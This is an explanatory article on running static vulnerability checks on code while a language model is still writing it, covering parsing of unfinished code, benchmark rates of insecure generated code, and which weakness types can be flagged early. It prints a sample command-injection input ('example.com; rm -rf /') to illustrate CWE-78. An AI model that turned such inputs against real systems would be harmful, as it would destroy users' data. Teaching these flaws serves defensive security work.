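# Static vulnerability analysis of unfinished code while a language model writes it

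## Static analysis and code written token by token

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Software teams mostly use it to look for security faults in files that a developer has finished. A large language model writes a program in small pieces from start to end, so a checker can read the code as it arrives. Static vulnerability analysis of unfinished code inspects the program during this process, while there is still time to change what the model writes next. How well this can work depends on the kind of fault, because some faults are visible in a single line and others depend on lines the model has not yet written.

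### How a language model emits code

The pieces are tokens, short strings such as `os`, `.system` or `(` from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes the request and all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the model emits a token that marks the end. If q stands for the request and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of a program, the probability of that program is a product with one factor per token:

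P(x₁ … xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The procedure can either pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Under sampling, the same request may produce a safe program on one run and an unsafe one on the next, so studies of generated code often report rates over many runs. Neither procedure revises earlier tokens, and each token influences the probabilities of all later ones.

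The prefix is the code so far, from the first token to the current one. A completion is any text that could follow the prefix and make a whole program. A prefix usually has many completions, some secure and some not. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, treats this as a basic obstacle because a half-written program that has not yet sanitised some untrusted input may still do so later, so nobody can tell yet whether the program is insecure. He therefore prefers models that generate the whole program at once. His argument is right about some prefixes and wrong about others, as a very short program can show.

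### A shell command in five lines

The Python function below runs in a web application built with Flask, a web framework. It takes a host name from the visitor's request and tests whether that host responds. The file imports `os` and `request` above this function.

```python
def ping():
    host = request.args.get("host")
    if host:
        cmd = "ping -c 1 " + host
        os.system(cmd)
```

The function does its job. If a visitor sends `example.com`, the shell runs one ping. If a visitor sends `example.com; rm -rf /`, the shell runs the ping and then tries to delete the file system, because a semicolon separates commands in Unix. This fault has the number CWE-78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public list of kinds of software weakness that the American organisation MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE-78* defines it as building an operating-system command from outside input without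 neutralising the characters that could change the command, and describes a nearly identical case with the `nslookup` program. The usual repair avoids the shell: `subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host])` passes the host name as one separate argument, and the semicolon loses its meaning. (A "host name" that starts with a dash could still pass for an option of `ping`. That is a different weakness, CWE-88.)

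A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, but attackers may not be able to exploit every instance of it. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) uses "vulnerability" only for instances that attackers can exploit.

One way an analyser can view the five lines is as a syntax tree, which a parser builds to represent the nested structure of the code. The function definition is at the top. It contains an assignment and an `if` statement, the `if` contains a second assignment and a call, and the call contains the name `os.system` and its argument `cmd`. An analyser can find every call to `os.system` from the tree alone, but the tree doesn't record where `cmd` came from.

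Control flow is the order in which statements can run. This function has two paths. If the host name is empty, the function ends after line 3; otherwise, lines 4 and 5 run. The condition can determine whether the function is safe. If the model had written `if host in ALLOWED_HOSTS:` on line 3, with a fixed list of harmless names, the function would be safe even with the other four lines unchanged.

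Data flow is the route that values take through a program. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes a graph whose nodes are the parts of a program that carry values at run time, so the expression `host` has a node and the `if` statement has none. In the strict sense, data flow preserves the value at every step, so the flow from `host` ends at line 4, where the plus sign makes a new string. Taint analysis also treats anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted, which lets it follow the visitor's text from `request.args.get` through `host` and `cmd` into `os.system`.

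A taint rule needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, the operations where it can do harm. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) gives `request.args.get` as an example of a source and `os.system` as a call open to command injection. The rule may also list sanitisers, which make data safe before it reaches a sink. Semgrep's *Taint analysis* explains that the analyser reports a finding when tainted data reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser. For example, `shlex.quote` quotes text so that the shell reads it as a single word. If line 4 read `"ping -c 1 " + shlex.quote(host)`, an analyser whose rule lists `shlex.quote` as a sanitiser would report nothing. If the programmer had instead written their own cleaning function and the rule did not list it, the analyser would raise a false alarm.

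Suppose the model has written only part of this code. After line 2, the prefix contains an untrusted value but nothing dangerous. After line 4, the tainted command has been built but not run, and the model could still print it, or ignore it and call `subprocess.run` with a list. A warning here would be a provisional finding, because some completions would remove it and others would confirm it. After line 5, the tainted string is in the sink, and a model that can only append text cannot insert a sanitiser before it. The finding is now final, meaning that no completion can remove it. Livshits's objection therefore holds for the first four lines but not once the fifth is complete.

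### Three analysers

Most work on generated code relies on a few existing tools. Bandit builds the syntax tree of a Python program and runs small security tests on it. Semgrep, which covers many languages, matches patterns that look like the code to be found, and it can also trace taint within a function. GitHub's CodeQL turns the code into a database, then runs queries that can follow data across functions. According to GitHub, the database includes the syntax tree, data-flow graph and control-flow graph.

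Bandit and CodeQL would flag line 5 of the example for different reasons. Bandit's *B605* test looks for the names of functions that start a shell, so one complete call to `os.system` is enough. The sample finding in its documentation is `os.system('/bin/echo hi')`, a fixed command that no visitor can influence, and Bandit gives such findings low severity. The CodeQL query in GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line* looks for user input that reaches a command. GitHub rates its precision as high, but the query is harder to use on unfinished code because it needs a database and the whole route from source to sink. Microsoft's *How does CodeQL analyze code?* explains that for compiled languages CodeQL gathers its data by watching the normal build, which fails if a C function is only half written.

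All these tools miss some kinds of vulnerability. Hermann and colleagues reviewed 246 static security analysers and found that together they can detect 161 CWEs, but that most focus on a small set of well-known weaknesses such as injection and memory errors. The analysers' findings are also rarely exploitable.

### How often working code is insecure

To count insecure programs one needs an oracle, meaning a test, an exploit or a judge that decides whether a finished program works and whether it is secure. Six benchmarks, each with its own oracle, supply most of the figures in this field:

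- CWEval, which Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, introduced, has 119 tasks on 31 CWEs in five programming languages and runs functional and security tests on the same program.
- SecCodeBench also runs the generated code, with functional tests and live exploit inputs.
- BaxBench asks for a complete server application and attacks it with exploits while it runs.
- SecEvalPlus has 140 Python tasks on the CWE Top 25, a list of especially serious weaknesses, with separate unit tests for function and for security.
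- RiskyPy has 73 Python tasks whose typical solutions set off Bandit or Semgrep, and it uses a language model as the judge.
- LLMSecEval uses CodeQL as its security oracle and does not check whether the code works.

All of these oracles make mistakes, some of them large. Leaving out functional tests is a serious omission even when the oracle is right, because, as Peng and colleagues point out, a program that does nothing avoids every vulnerability. The most useful single measure is therefore the secure-and-functional rate, the share of generated programs that both do the task and pass the security oracle. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested PromSec, which rewrites the prompt until Bandit reports fewer problems, with the model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on RiskyPy. The share of programs that the judge considered safe rose from 47.9%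 to 68.5%, but only 1.4% of the programs still worked, and the secure-and-functional rate fell from 31.5% to 1.4%.

A second measure, the share of working programs that are insecure, has a different denominator and is easily confused with the first. On BaxBench, Lunghi and colleagues found that 65.9% of the applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash worked and that 38.9% both worked and withstood the exploits. So 27% of all the applications worked but did not withstand the exploits, which is 41% of the working applications.

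The second measure best describes the risk to a developer who accepts any code that runs. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) computed it in *SecReason* for six open-weight reasoning models, which have downloadable weights and write out a long chain of thought before the answer. They gave each model 97 tasks from CWEval and 76 from SecCodeBench, in Python, JavaScript, Java, C and C++, and counted a program as insecure if it passed the functional tests but failed at least one security test.

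| Model | Insecure share of working programs, CWEval | Insecure share of working programs, SecCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 34.9% | 61.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 26.1% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.5% | 52.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 19.1% | 44.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.2% | 42.6% |

Over both benchmarks, 324 of 888 working programs were insecure, a little more than a third. This is not an estimate for everyday code, because CWEval's tasks all involve a risky operation and their wording gives no hint about security, so a model has more chances to go wrong than in ordinary programming. The same model's results can also differ considerably between benchmarks.

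Han and colleagues left out closed models because their providers return only summaries of the reasoning. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses that omission by running 32 models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100 times on each of the 119 CWEval tasks. In every family, the newest models write more code that is both working and secure than the oldest. No family has closed the gap between working code and working, secure code, though, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is as wide as the one earlier work reported for Llama, Meta's open-weight family. Most models still fail on log injection (CWE-117), where outside text can forge entries in a log. The newest proprietary models even got worse on some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had handled. It would be unwise to assume that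 the next release will make checkers unnecessary.

### When to step in

One can try to prevent insecure code by training the model differently, changing the prompt, intervening during generation or repairing the result.

Training can greatly increase the share of secure programs a model writes. Livshits cites a method called prefix tuning that raised it from 59% to 92% for CodeGen-2.7B, a small, older model, though later work found that the method can make the code less correct. Training also requires access to the model's weights, and it doesn't check individual programs. A prompt is the easiest thing to change, but it doesn't check them either. Han and colleagues told two models that their code would run under strict security requirements and that they should reread their drafts for weaknesses. On tasks where the models had erred without help, up to 29.7% of the runs still produced working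 but insecure code. In 72% of the insecure runs, the model had identified the potential vulnerability in its reasoning but left it in the code.

Checking code after generation makes it possible to analyse the whole program. However, if the check finds a vulnerability, the model must usually write the whole response again. The check may also come too late, because coding agents often write and execute code without a person reviewing it first.

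A check during generation could save much of the rewriting. If the checker stops the model at line 5 of the example, the model has to redo one or two lines. Han and colleagues compared warnings given during generation with a repair loop that applied the same rules and warning text after the code was finished. The loop used 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens. Its secure-and-functional rate was at most six points lower, so in this comparison the timing affected token use more than security. Lunghi and colleagues report a wider spread. Their two methods that intervene during generation used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many tokens as unguided generation, and the iterative methods used up to 24.1 times as many.

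An early warning may also keep the model from building on the flaw. Suppose a program looks up a user's logins with the shell command `last | grep` followed by the user name, and the next twenty lines process the filtered output. The safe version passes a list of arguments without a shell, so it can't use the pipe. The filter has to move into Python, and some of those twenty lines may have to change too. A warning at the first line avoids this rework. Lunghi and colleagues note that early choices tend to stick, so a model that has imported a package tends to use it. Reasoning models usually draft the code well before they deliver it, which leaves some room for early correction.

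A method that uses fewer tokens can still take longer. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash needs only 1.2 to 3 seconds per program. With that model, one of the two methods of Lunghi and colleagues used at most 1.7 times the usual number of tokens but took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long. Their harness ran the analyser after every line and had to restart the request after every alert. On all three benchmarks, the method was slower than a repair loop that ran the same analyser on finished programs.

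## Parsing code that is not finished

Bandit's test for `os.system` searches a syntax tree, which a parser has to build first. An ordinary parser, such as the one in a compiler, follows a grammar that lists the permitted forms of each construct. A Python call, for example, needs an expression, an opening bracket, any arguments and a closing bracket. If the text stops after `os.system(`, it doesn't match the grammar, so the parser reports a syntax error and returns no tree. The analyser then cannot check even the finished lines above the break. Han and colleagues identify this as the obstacle to running Semgrep or Bandit at arbitrary points in a token stream.

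A parser can also report an error in a misleading place. The release notes for Python 3.10 show a dictionary that opens with `{` on the first line and never closes. Older versions reported the error at a correct statement on line 3, while version 3.10 reports it at the opening bracket. The missing closing bracket would be a mistake in a finished file, but in a prefix the model may not have written it yet.

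A checker therefore has to distinguish between a valid program, text that could still become one, and text that no continuation can repair. Python's interactive prompt has the same problem, because it must decide after each line whether to run the statement or wait for more. *codeop* (Zadka and Hudson) documents a function for this decision, `compile_command`, which returns compiled code for valid input, returns `None` for a prefix of valid input, and raises an exception for a real error. It correctly returns `None` for `os.system(`, but this gives an analyser no compiled code to search.

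### Error recovery in Tree-sitter

Text editors have long had to parse unfinished code, since a file is syntactically broken much of the time while somebody types in it. Tree-sitter is a parsing library written for editors. The aims listed in its *Introduction* include parsing on every keystroke and giving useful results despite syntax errors. A model that appends tokens gives the parser much the same input as a fast typist who never goes back. Han and colleagues use Tree-sitter in SecReason, their checker for the code that reasoning models draft.

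Tree-sitter is fast because it reuses earlier work. As its *Advanced Parsing* page describes, the checker first edits the old tree, giving the byte positions where the text changed. It then parses the new text and passes in the old tree, and the new tree shares structure with the old one. A checker that parsed a 1,000-token program from scratch after every token would process 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 tokens. With reuse, the work in each round depends mainly on the new text.

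According to the documentation of Emacs Tree-sitter, which connects the library to the Emacs editor, the edit must exactly match the change in the text. This is easy for a model that only appends, because the edit's start and old end are both the old length of the text, and its new end is the new length. The usual mistake is to count characters instead of bytes. The letter `é` takes two bytes in UTF-8, so after one `é` in a comment, every later edit would be off by one byte.

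When code does not fit the grammar, Tree-sitter still returns a tree and marks the errors in it. According to Tree-sitter's *Query Syntax*, an ERROR node holds text that the parser did not recognise. A MISSING node stands for a token, such as a semicolon, that the parser inserted to repair the code. It has zero width because the token is not in the text. The parser keeps the insertion only if the resulting tree has the lowest error cost, a penalty it uses to compare possible repairs. astro-tools' *Error reporting* gives an example from a tool for spacecraft scripts, in which the second line is an assignment that breaks off after the equals sign. The tool raises no exception and returns a partial tree and one error record with the line and column.

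### One call in three rounds

Han and colleagues illustrate the process with an import and a shell command. In the trees below, the numbers are byte positions, and each end position is just after the last character.

In round 1 the text is `import os` and a line break, ten bytes in all.

```
module
└─ import_statement       0–9     import os
```

The import parses without error and ends at byte 9. The checker passes the import to the rules and adds 9 to its set of already handled end positions.

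In round 2 the model has appended `os.system(`, and the text is 20 bytes long.

```
module
├─ import_statement       0–9     import os
└─ ERROR                  10–20   os.system(
```

The checker skips the import because 9 is already in the set. It also skips the call, which lacks its arguments and closing bracket.

In round 3 the model has finished the line, and the text is 35 bytes long.

```
module
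├─ import_statement       0–9     import os
└─ expression_statement   10–35
   └─ call
      ├─ attribute                os.system
      └─ argument_list            (f"ping {host}")
```

The second statement now parses without errors and ends at byte 35. That position is not in the set, so the checker treats the statement as newly completed, stores 35 and runs the rules on it. A rule that matches `os.system` can fire before the model writes the next line.

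A statement therefore counts as complete when it parses cleanly at a new end position. The checker must apply this test to each statement, not to the whole tree. Neovim's *treesitter.txt* defines `has_error` as true for any node that is a syntax error or contains one, so in round 2 it is also true for `module`, even though the import is fine.

A statement can pass this test too early. Suppose the model has written `cmd = "ping -c 1 " + host`. This parses, but the next token may be `_quoted`, which would change `host` to `host_quoted`, a different and harmless variable. A checker can avoid this mistake by waiting for a line break outside all brackets in Python, or for the semicolon in C and Java.

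MISSING nodes can cause another kind of false alarm. If Tree-sitter repaired `requests.get(url` by inserting the closing bracket, the result would look like an ordinary call in the tree. A rule that flags web requests without a timeout would fire, even though the model may be about to write `, timeout=5)`. According to Tree-sitter's documentation, a search for ERROR nodes does not find MISSING ones, so the checker has to look for both.

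It is also unwise to rely on the exact shape of a repaired tree. *The Error Corpus*, a note on Tree-sitter's own tests, requires only that most of the tree survive an error, and warns that changes to a language's grammar can alter the expected result. A statement inside an unfinished function may therefore be under an ERROR node instead of a function definition. Rules that check only the statement still work, but a rule that depends on whether the statement belongs to a public web route may not.

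### What error recovery adds to detection

Han and colleagues measured the benefit by running the same Semgrep rules on whole files and on SecReason's stream of statements. They used 2,878 samples in Python, JavaScript, Java and C, of which 1,192 were incomplete snippets. Half of the samples were vulnerable code from Purple Llama, Meta's collection of security tests for language models, and half were harmless solutions from the programming site Rosetta Code.

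Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the scan flags, and precision is the share of flagged samples that are vulnerable. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Language | Recall on incomplete snippets, whole file | Recall on incomplete snippets, streaming | F1 on complete code, whole file | F1 on complete code, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 39.2% | 54.4% | 80.6% | 78.6% |
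| JavaScript | 9.1% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 15.6% |
| Java | 8.5% | 21.0% | 34.1% | 32.6% |
| C | 20.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% | 40.8% |

On incomplete snippets, recall rose by 12.5 to 15.2 percentage points. On complete code, reading the program piece by piece changed F1 by at most 2 points. For Python code there, recall stayed at 78.8% but precision fell from 82.5% to 78.4%, which means more false alarms.

The streaming scan still missed almost half of the vulnerable Python snippets and about four fifths of those in Java. Han and colleagues attribute the low scores in Java and JavaScript to the rules, which cover few of the faults in these samples, and a better parser would not detect faults that no rule covers.

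They also report precision of 95.6% to 100% on the incomplete snippets, but a scanner that flagged every snippet would reach roughly 90%. The published rates imply that about nine in ten of these snippets are vulnerable, and in Java about 200 of 206. The test is good evidence that error recovery finds more faults in broken code, but it provides very little evidence of how often error recovery would raise a false alarm on a safe prefix.

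### When another method fits better

SecReason depends on Tree-sitter and on an analyser that accepts single statements. Someone who wants to keep an existing analyser unchanged has to give it text that its own parser accepts.

The easiest way to handle unfinished code is to run the analyser only when the code so far parses. This suits Python, where the file is valid after most finished lines. However, a header such as `if host:` needs a body, a decorator needs a function, and a `try` block needs an `except` or a `finally`. The analyser therefore can't check a dangerous call near the top of a long `try` block until the model reaches the `except`. The method works poorly for Java, because the braces around the class and the method stay open and a strict parser rejects everything until the end. Zadka and Hudson mention that when `compile_command` is used for the test, the parser can in rare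 cases, such as a backslash followed by two line breaks, stop early, report success and ignore the rest of the text.

A checker can instead close the open brackets itself. It keeps a stack of the brackets and quotes that the model has opened, copies the prefix, and appends the matching closers in reverse order. After a finished Java statement, adding two or three braces is usually enough to make the code parse. In the middle of a statement, the checker must also add code, such as a dummy operand after `"ping -c 1 " +` or a `pass` in an empty Python block. This method is the right choice for a strict analyser and a language with braces, but the analyser examines an ending that the model did not write. A finding about code that is present, such as a call to `os.system`, usually still holds, but a report of a missing time limit or permission check may be about the invented ending.

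In island parsing, the grammar describes only the constructs of interest, such as calls and assignments (the islands), and the parser skips everything between them (the water). Joern, an open-source analyser that turns code into a graph, used such a parser for C so it could read source files without their headers or a working build. The approach makes sense for old dialects and for fragments with large gaps, as long as the rules only check which functions the code calls.

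Tracing data is harder, because an analyser may parse every line and still fail to identify what the names refer to. In *Large Language Model-Aided Partial Program Dependence Analysis*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) ran Joern on fourteen lines of Java from a Stack Overflow answer. On the bare lines, Joern found none of the data dependencies, which are the links between a statement that sets a value and a statement that uses it. When they wrapped the lines in a dummy method, Joern found a few. It still missed those that ran through `codec`, `fileIn` and `in`, which the snippet never declares, and through the class `LineReader`, which the snippet never imports.

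Partial program analysis tries to supply this missing context. Dagenais and Hendren (2008), in *Enabling Static Analysis for Partial Java Programs*, inferred unknown types from the way the code uses them. If a program assigns the result of an unknown method to a `String` variable, for instance, the method probably returns a `String`. Rong and colleagues give the job to a language model:

1. The model receives the snippet and writes the missing declarations, types and imports around it.
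2. A compiler checks the result. The model gets back only the messages that help to resolve unknown names, and tries again until the program compiles or the attempts run out.
3. Joern analyses the compiled version.
4. The system discards every dependency that does not concern the original lines.

On two sets of Stack Overflow snippets, having a language model guess the missing context before Joern analysed the code raised Joern's recall by 26.2% and 71.3%. This approach was also more precise than models trained to predict the dependencies directly. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but the guesses can still be wrong for the project at hand. Rong and colleagues also tested only dependencies and exception handling, not vulnerability detection.

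The method solves a different problem from error recovery. Rong and colleagues define a partial program as a syntactically valid part of a larger one, which rules out a prefix that ends at `os.system(`. A prefix also tends to contain its own imports and local variables, because they come before the lines that use them. It mostly lacks code from other files. If the checker can read those files, it should give them to the analyser. If it can't, a round of guessing and compiling may be worth the time at the end of a function, but probably not after every token.

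Wang (2024), in *Modeling and Detecting Security Vulnerabilities with Static Analysis*, built a taint checker that traces data through code and warns a human programmer during typing. It uses pointer analysis, which works out which variables can refer to the same object, and updates the result as the program changes. Wang reports that it found all the potential vulnerabilities in Securibench Micro, with few false positives. That benchmark consists of small test programs with planted faults, so larger projects may well be harder.

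### Where parsing fails and how to notice

Most of these failures produce no error message. The checker keeps running and finds nothing, or finds things that aren't there.

While the model is writing a long Python docstring, the string is unclosed, and a parser with error recovery may read some of its text as code. If the docstring contains a usage example with `os.system`, a rule can flag the documentation. Such a finding vanishes once the model writes the closing quotes, so a checker should hold back findings that come after an open quote. If the model never writes the closing quotes, the parser can treat the rest of the file as part of the string. A checker can detect this when the text keeps growing but the number of completed statements does not, and then search the raw lines for dangerous names instead.

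**Detecting the end of a Python function.** Unlike a C function, which ends with a brace, a Python function has no closing token. According to *Top-level components* in the Python language reference, the interactive prompt requires a blank line after a compound statement because the parser could not otherwise detect the end. In a file, a blank line does not end a function, which ends only when a less indented line begins or the text stops. The function therefore parses cleanly after the first line of its body and after each further line. A rule that looks for a missing check will fire after the first line and stop firing if the model adds the check on the third. Han and colleagues avoid this by postponing rules that need several statements, for example until the function has ended.

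A C compiler's preprocessor replaces macros with their definitions before the file is parsed, but Tree-sitter parses the text as written. After `#define RUN(x) system(x)`, Tree-sitter treats `RUN(cmd);` as a call to a function named `RUN`, so a rule that looks for calls to `system` misses it. Other macros contain half of a construct, such as an opening brace, and cause ERROR nodes in valid code. If an ERROR node remains after the model has finished the file and the compiler has accepted it, a macro is probably the cause. Running the preprocessor on the code written so far can help if the headers are available. Otherwise, the rules need to include the project's own macro names.

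Chat models usually mark code with a markdown fence, a line of three backticks that may carry a language tag such as `py`. SecReason uses the tag to select the grammar and does not analyse code that the model drafts outside a fence. Tree-sitter can restrict parsing to chosen ranges of a document, so a checker can skip the prose and keep the code's original positions. Coding agents often send code inside a JSON string instead, with each line break written as `\n`, and the checker has to decode the string before parsing it.

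Joining the fences also creates errors, because a reasoning model may draft the same function several times. Han and colleagues examined 70 findings that SecReason reported in the reasoning behind programs that turned out to be secure. In 25 of them, the rules had wrongly flagged partial code spread over separate fences. An unbalanced fence is worse, because a checker that switches state at every fence will mistake prose for code and code for prose from then on. In one of their runs, an unbalanced fence suppressed the warnings and the model delivered an insecure program. A fence with a language tag can only open a block, so a checker can use it to correct its state.

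## Which vulnerabilities can be detected before a function is finished

A checker can tell early whether code is vulnerable if the evidence is in the statement the model has just written or in the code above it. This is true of weak hash functions and disabled certificate checks and, in most straight-line code, of injection, path traversal and use after free. Memory leaks and unreleased locks take longer to confirm, because the model can still add code to free the memory or release the lock until execution leaves the scope. Even a complete function may not be enough to detect missing authorisation and most race conditions, because they depend on code elsewhere in the project.

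### Three verdicts on a prefix

A useful concept for this problem is the bad prefix, which comes from runtime verification, the checking of a running program's events against a specification. A bad prefix is a finite sequence of events that breaks the specification whatever happens next. For the specification "never read a file after closing it", the sequence open, close, read is a bad prefix because no later event can undo the read. The specification "close every file you open" has no bad prefix while the program keeps running, because the program may still close the file.

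The same idea applies to a program that grows by one token at a time. Let p be the prefix, R a rule, and M(p) the set of completions that the checker takes into account. The rule then has one of three verdicts:

- The finding is final if R matches p + c for every c in M(p).
- The rule is cleared if R matches p + c for no c in M(p).
- The rule is open if R matches for some completions and not for others.

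An open rule may already have a match, in which case the finding is provisional, or it may have none. In the tables below, "open" refers only to rules with no match yet.

A model can always add `eval(request.args["x"])` to an unfinished function, so a checker can never rule out that the finished function will match a rule. The checker should therefore check individual operations, such as one call or one allocation. It can clear a call once no later text could make that call match the rule.

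Liu, Li and colleagues, in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, define nearly the same verdicts for a language model that looks for bugs in a function without seeing the rest of the project. A property is "locally true" if it holds for every completion of the function, "locally false" if it holds for none, and "realizable" if it holds for at least one. A completion here adds the missing types, callers and libraries around a whole function. A prefix lacks both this surrounding code and its own ending. Finishing the function supplies only the ending, so some findings stay provisional afterwards.

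One completion that removes a finding is enough to show that the finding is provisional, but showing that it is final requires an argument about all completions. Liu and colleagues likewise point out that a concrete completion proves that a bug is possible, while a failed search for one does not prove that the bug is impossible. Before someone marks a rule's matches as final, they should try to write a completion that removes the finding.

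This exercise turns up some surprises. Suppose a model has written `row = db.execute(sql).fetchone()` and `sql` contains text from a visitor. The call is complete, but the line can still continue:

```python
row = db.execute(sql).fetchone() if num.isdecimal() else None
```

Python evaluates the condition first, so the query runs only if `num` consists of digits. In a list comprehension, code after the call can also make it safe. In `[os.system(c) for c in COMMANDS]`, `c` gets its value to the right of the call. A data-flow finding in Python is therefore final only at the end of the statement, not at the call's closing bracket. In C, a condition comes before the call it protects, so the model can't make a finished call safe by adding a condition after it.

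### From a rule match to a vulnerability

An analyser's rules match patterns in the program's text or in the data flow derived from it. Whether a match is a vulnerability depends on who calls the code, what data it receives and where it runs. For example, Semgrep has a rule against web servers that listen on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network interface. Lunghi and colleagues explain that the applications in BaxBench run inside containers and must listen on that address so that the tests can reach them. Semgrep's match is final once that line is written, even though the line is correct in this setting.

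The difference between a match and a vulnerability also makes M(p) hard to choose. If every program that compiles counts as a completion, hardly any vulnerability is final. For example, a Python file could end with `os.system = print`, and every earlier call to `os.system` would then print its command instead of running it. A checker should not withhold a warning because such a line might follow.

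Very loose completions can also make a safe function look vulnerable. Liu and colleagues give an example from cURL, a program and library for transferring data. The function encodes 16 random bytes as text, checks that the reported length fits a 40-byte buffer, and copies the text with `strcpy`, which copies until it reaches a zero byte. An AI-generated bug report claimed that the copy could overflow the buffer. This could happen if the encoding function returned 40 letters without a zero byte and reported a length of 20. Such a function would compile, but no programmer would expect an encoding function to behave that way.

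Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of completions matters. Their tool, WitGen, has OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a function's missing surroundings and an input, then runs the result to see whether the supposed bug occurs. They tested it on twelve bug reports that cURL's developers had rejected. WitGen produced the bug for ten of the reports when any program that compiled was acceptable. It produced four when GPT-5.4 could use only surroundings it judged plausible, and none when the researchers added facts about the callers and the environment by hand. The drop to none is weak evidence, because the added facts repeat the developers' own reasons for rejecting the reports. WitGen also built working demonstrations of 43 out of 50 real vulnerabilities from a public database. The tool received the type and location of each bug in advance, so these figures do not show how well it would find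 bugs.

M(p) should therefore contain what a competent programmer might plausibly write, with library functions that behave as documented. People may judge plausibility differently, but this affects rules that only search the text much less than rules meant to establish a vulnerability.

### Sorting weaknesses by where the evidence lies

How early a finding can become final depends mainly on which code the rule has to check. The table below is based on reasoning from the definitions above, not on measurements. It assumes plausible completions and a model that can only append. "Final" refers to the rule match, and the last column lists circumstances that would make the match harmless or leave it undecided.

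| Evidence | Weakness | Earliest final finding | What could still excuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the statement | CWE-327, weak cryptography | End of the call `hashlib.md5(x)` | The hash has no security purpose |
| In the statement | CWE-295, no certificate check | End of the call with `verify=False` | The program only contacts a local test server |
| In the statement | CWE-798, hard-coded credentials | End of the assignment | The value is a placeholder |
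| In the statement | CWE-95, code injection through `eval` | End of the statement with `eval` | The text comes from the program itself |
| In the statement | CWE-502, unsafe deserialisation | End of the statement with `pickle.loads` | The program wrote the data itself |
| Above | CWE-89, SQL injection | End of the statement that runs the query | A helper that the model has yet to write cleans the value |
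| Above | CWE-22, path traversal | End of the statement that opens the file | A helper that the model has yet to write checks the path |
| Above | CWE-416, use after free | The use of the pointer | The function that seemed to free the memory does not |
| Above | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | The write, if both sizes are visible | The caller supplies a large enough buffer |
| Below | CWE-401, memory leak | A `return` or scope end without a release | Another data structure still holds the pointer |
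| Below | CWE-667, improper locking | A `return` with the lock still held | The caller releases the lock |
| Below | CWE-252, unchecked return value | The first step that relies on the result | The call cannot fail in this program |
| Below | CWE-614, cookie without the Secure flag | The statement that sends the cookie | The server adds the flag |
| Outside | CWE-862, missing authorisation | Usually none inside the function | Middleware checks permissions |
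| Outside | CWE-352, cross-site request forgery | Usually none inside the function | The application checks a token on every request |
| Outside | CWE-362, race condition | Usually none inside the function | Only one thread runs the code |

How early an analyzer can detect a vulnerability depends on the rule and the programming interface as well as the CWE number. It can apply a rule that forbids `eval` altogether by checking a single statement, but if the rule only reports `eval` when user input reaches it, the analyzer also has to check the code above.

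### In the statement itself

These are the easiest findings to make early. The checker still has to wait for the whole call, because a later argument can change the call's meaning. After `hashlib.md5(data`, the model may add `usedforsecurity=False`, which declares that the hash is not used for security, and Bandit then does not flag the call. A comment such as `# nosec` after the closing bracket also makes Bandit suppress its finding, so a checker that respects these comments has to wait for the line break.

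Some omissions can also be detected before the function is finished. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that hashes a password with `sha256(pw)` and leaves out the salt, a random value that makes equal passwords produce different hashes. A checker can detect this as soon as the call is complete, because it only has to confirm that the lines above did not already mix a salt into `pw`.

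A final match on a hard-coded credential may not indicate a vulnerability. After the model writes `password = "changeme"`, the string stays in the file, but the next line may replace the variable's value with one from the environment, or the program may be a tutorial. A rule can establish that a string literal looks like a password, but the text alone rarely shows whether the password gives access to anything.

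### In the code above

In straight-line code, each statement runs once and in order, so the prefix already contains everything that affects the value reaching a sink. The checker can therefore decide at the sink whether it is vulnerable, and code written later won't change the result.

Wang demonstrates this with a small Java example, of which these are the important lines:

```java
b = a;
sink(b.f);
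a.f = source();
sink(b.f);
```

After the first line, `a` and `b` are two names for the same object. The third line stores untrusted data in that object, so the fourth line passes untrusted data to a sink. An analysis that ignores the order of statements reports both sinks, and its report on the second line is a false alarm. Wang's analysis processes the lines in order and reports only the sink on the fourth line, as soon as the programmer has typed that line. Wang argues that the analysis need not wait for more code, because the existing lines already contain the flaw.

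Inside a loop, this argument holds for findings but not for all-clears. A finding is final immediately, because nothing can undo the pass on which it occurs. But if the last three lines of the example were inside a loop, the second pass would carry the untrusted data back to the first sink, and the false alarm would become a correct one. The checker should therefore recheck the sinks in a loop when the loop closes, before treating an all-clear as final.

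A finding can also depend on a helper function that the model has not written yet. Python allows a function to call a helper that appears further down in the file, so a model may write `cmd = "ping -c 1 " + tidy(host)` before it writes `tidy`. The command is safe if `tidy` quotes the text for the shell, but open to injection if it only removes spaces at the ends. The finding therefore remains provisional until the model writes `tidy`, which may be long after the calling function ends. The checker can assume that unknown helpers pass untrusted data through, which causes false alarms, or that they clean it, which hides real faults. It is probably better to wait for the helper before interrupting the model with a warning, since models often write the helper soon after the call.

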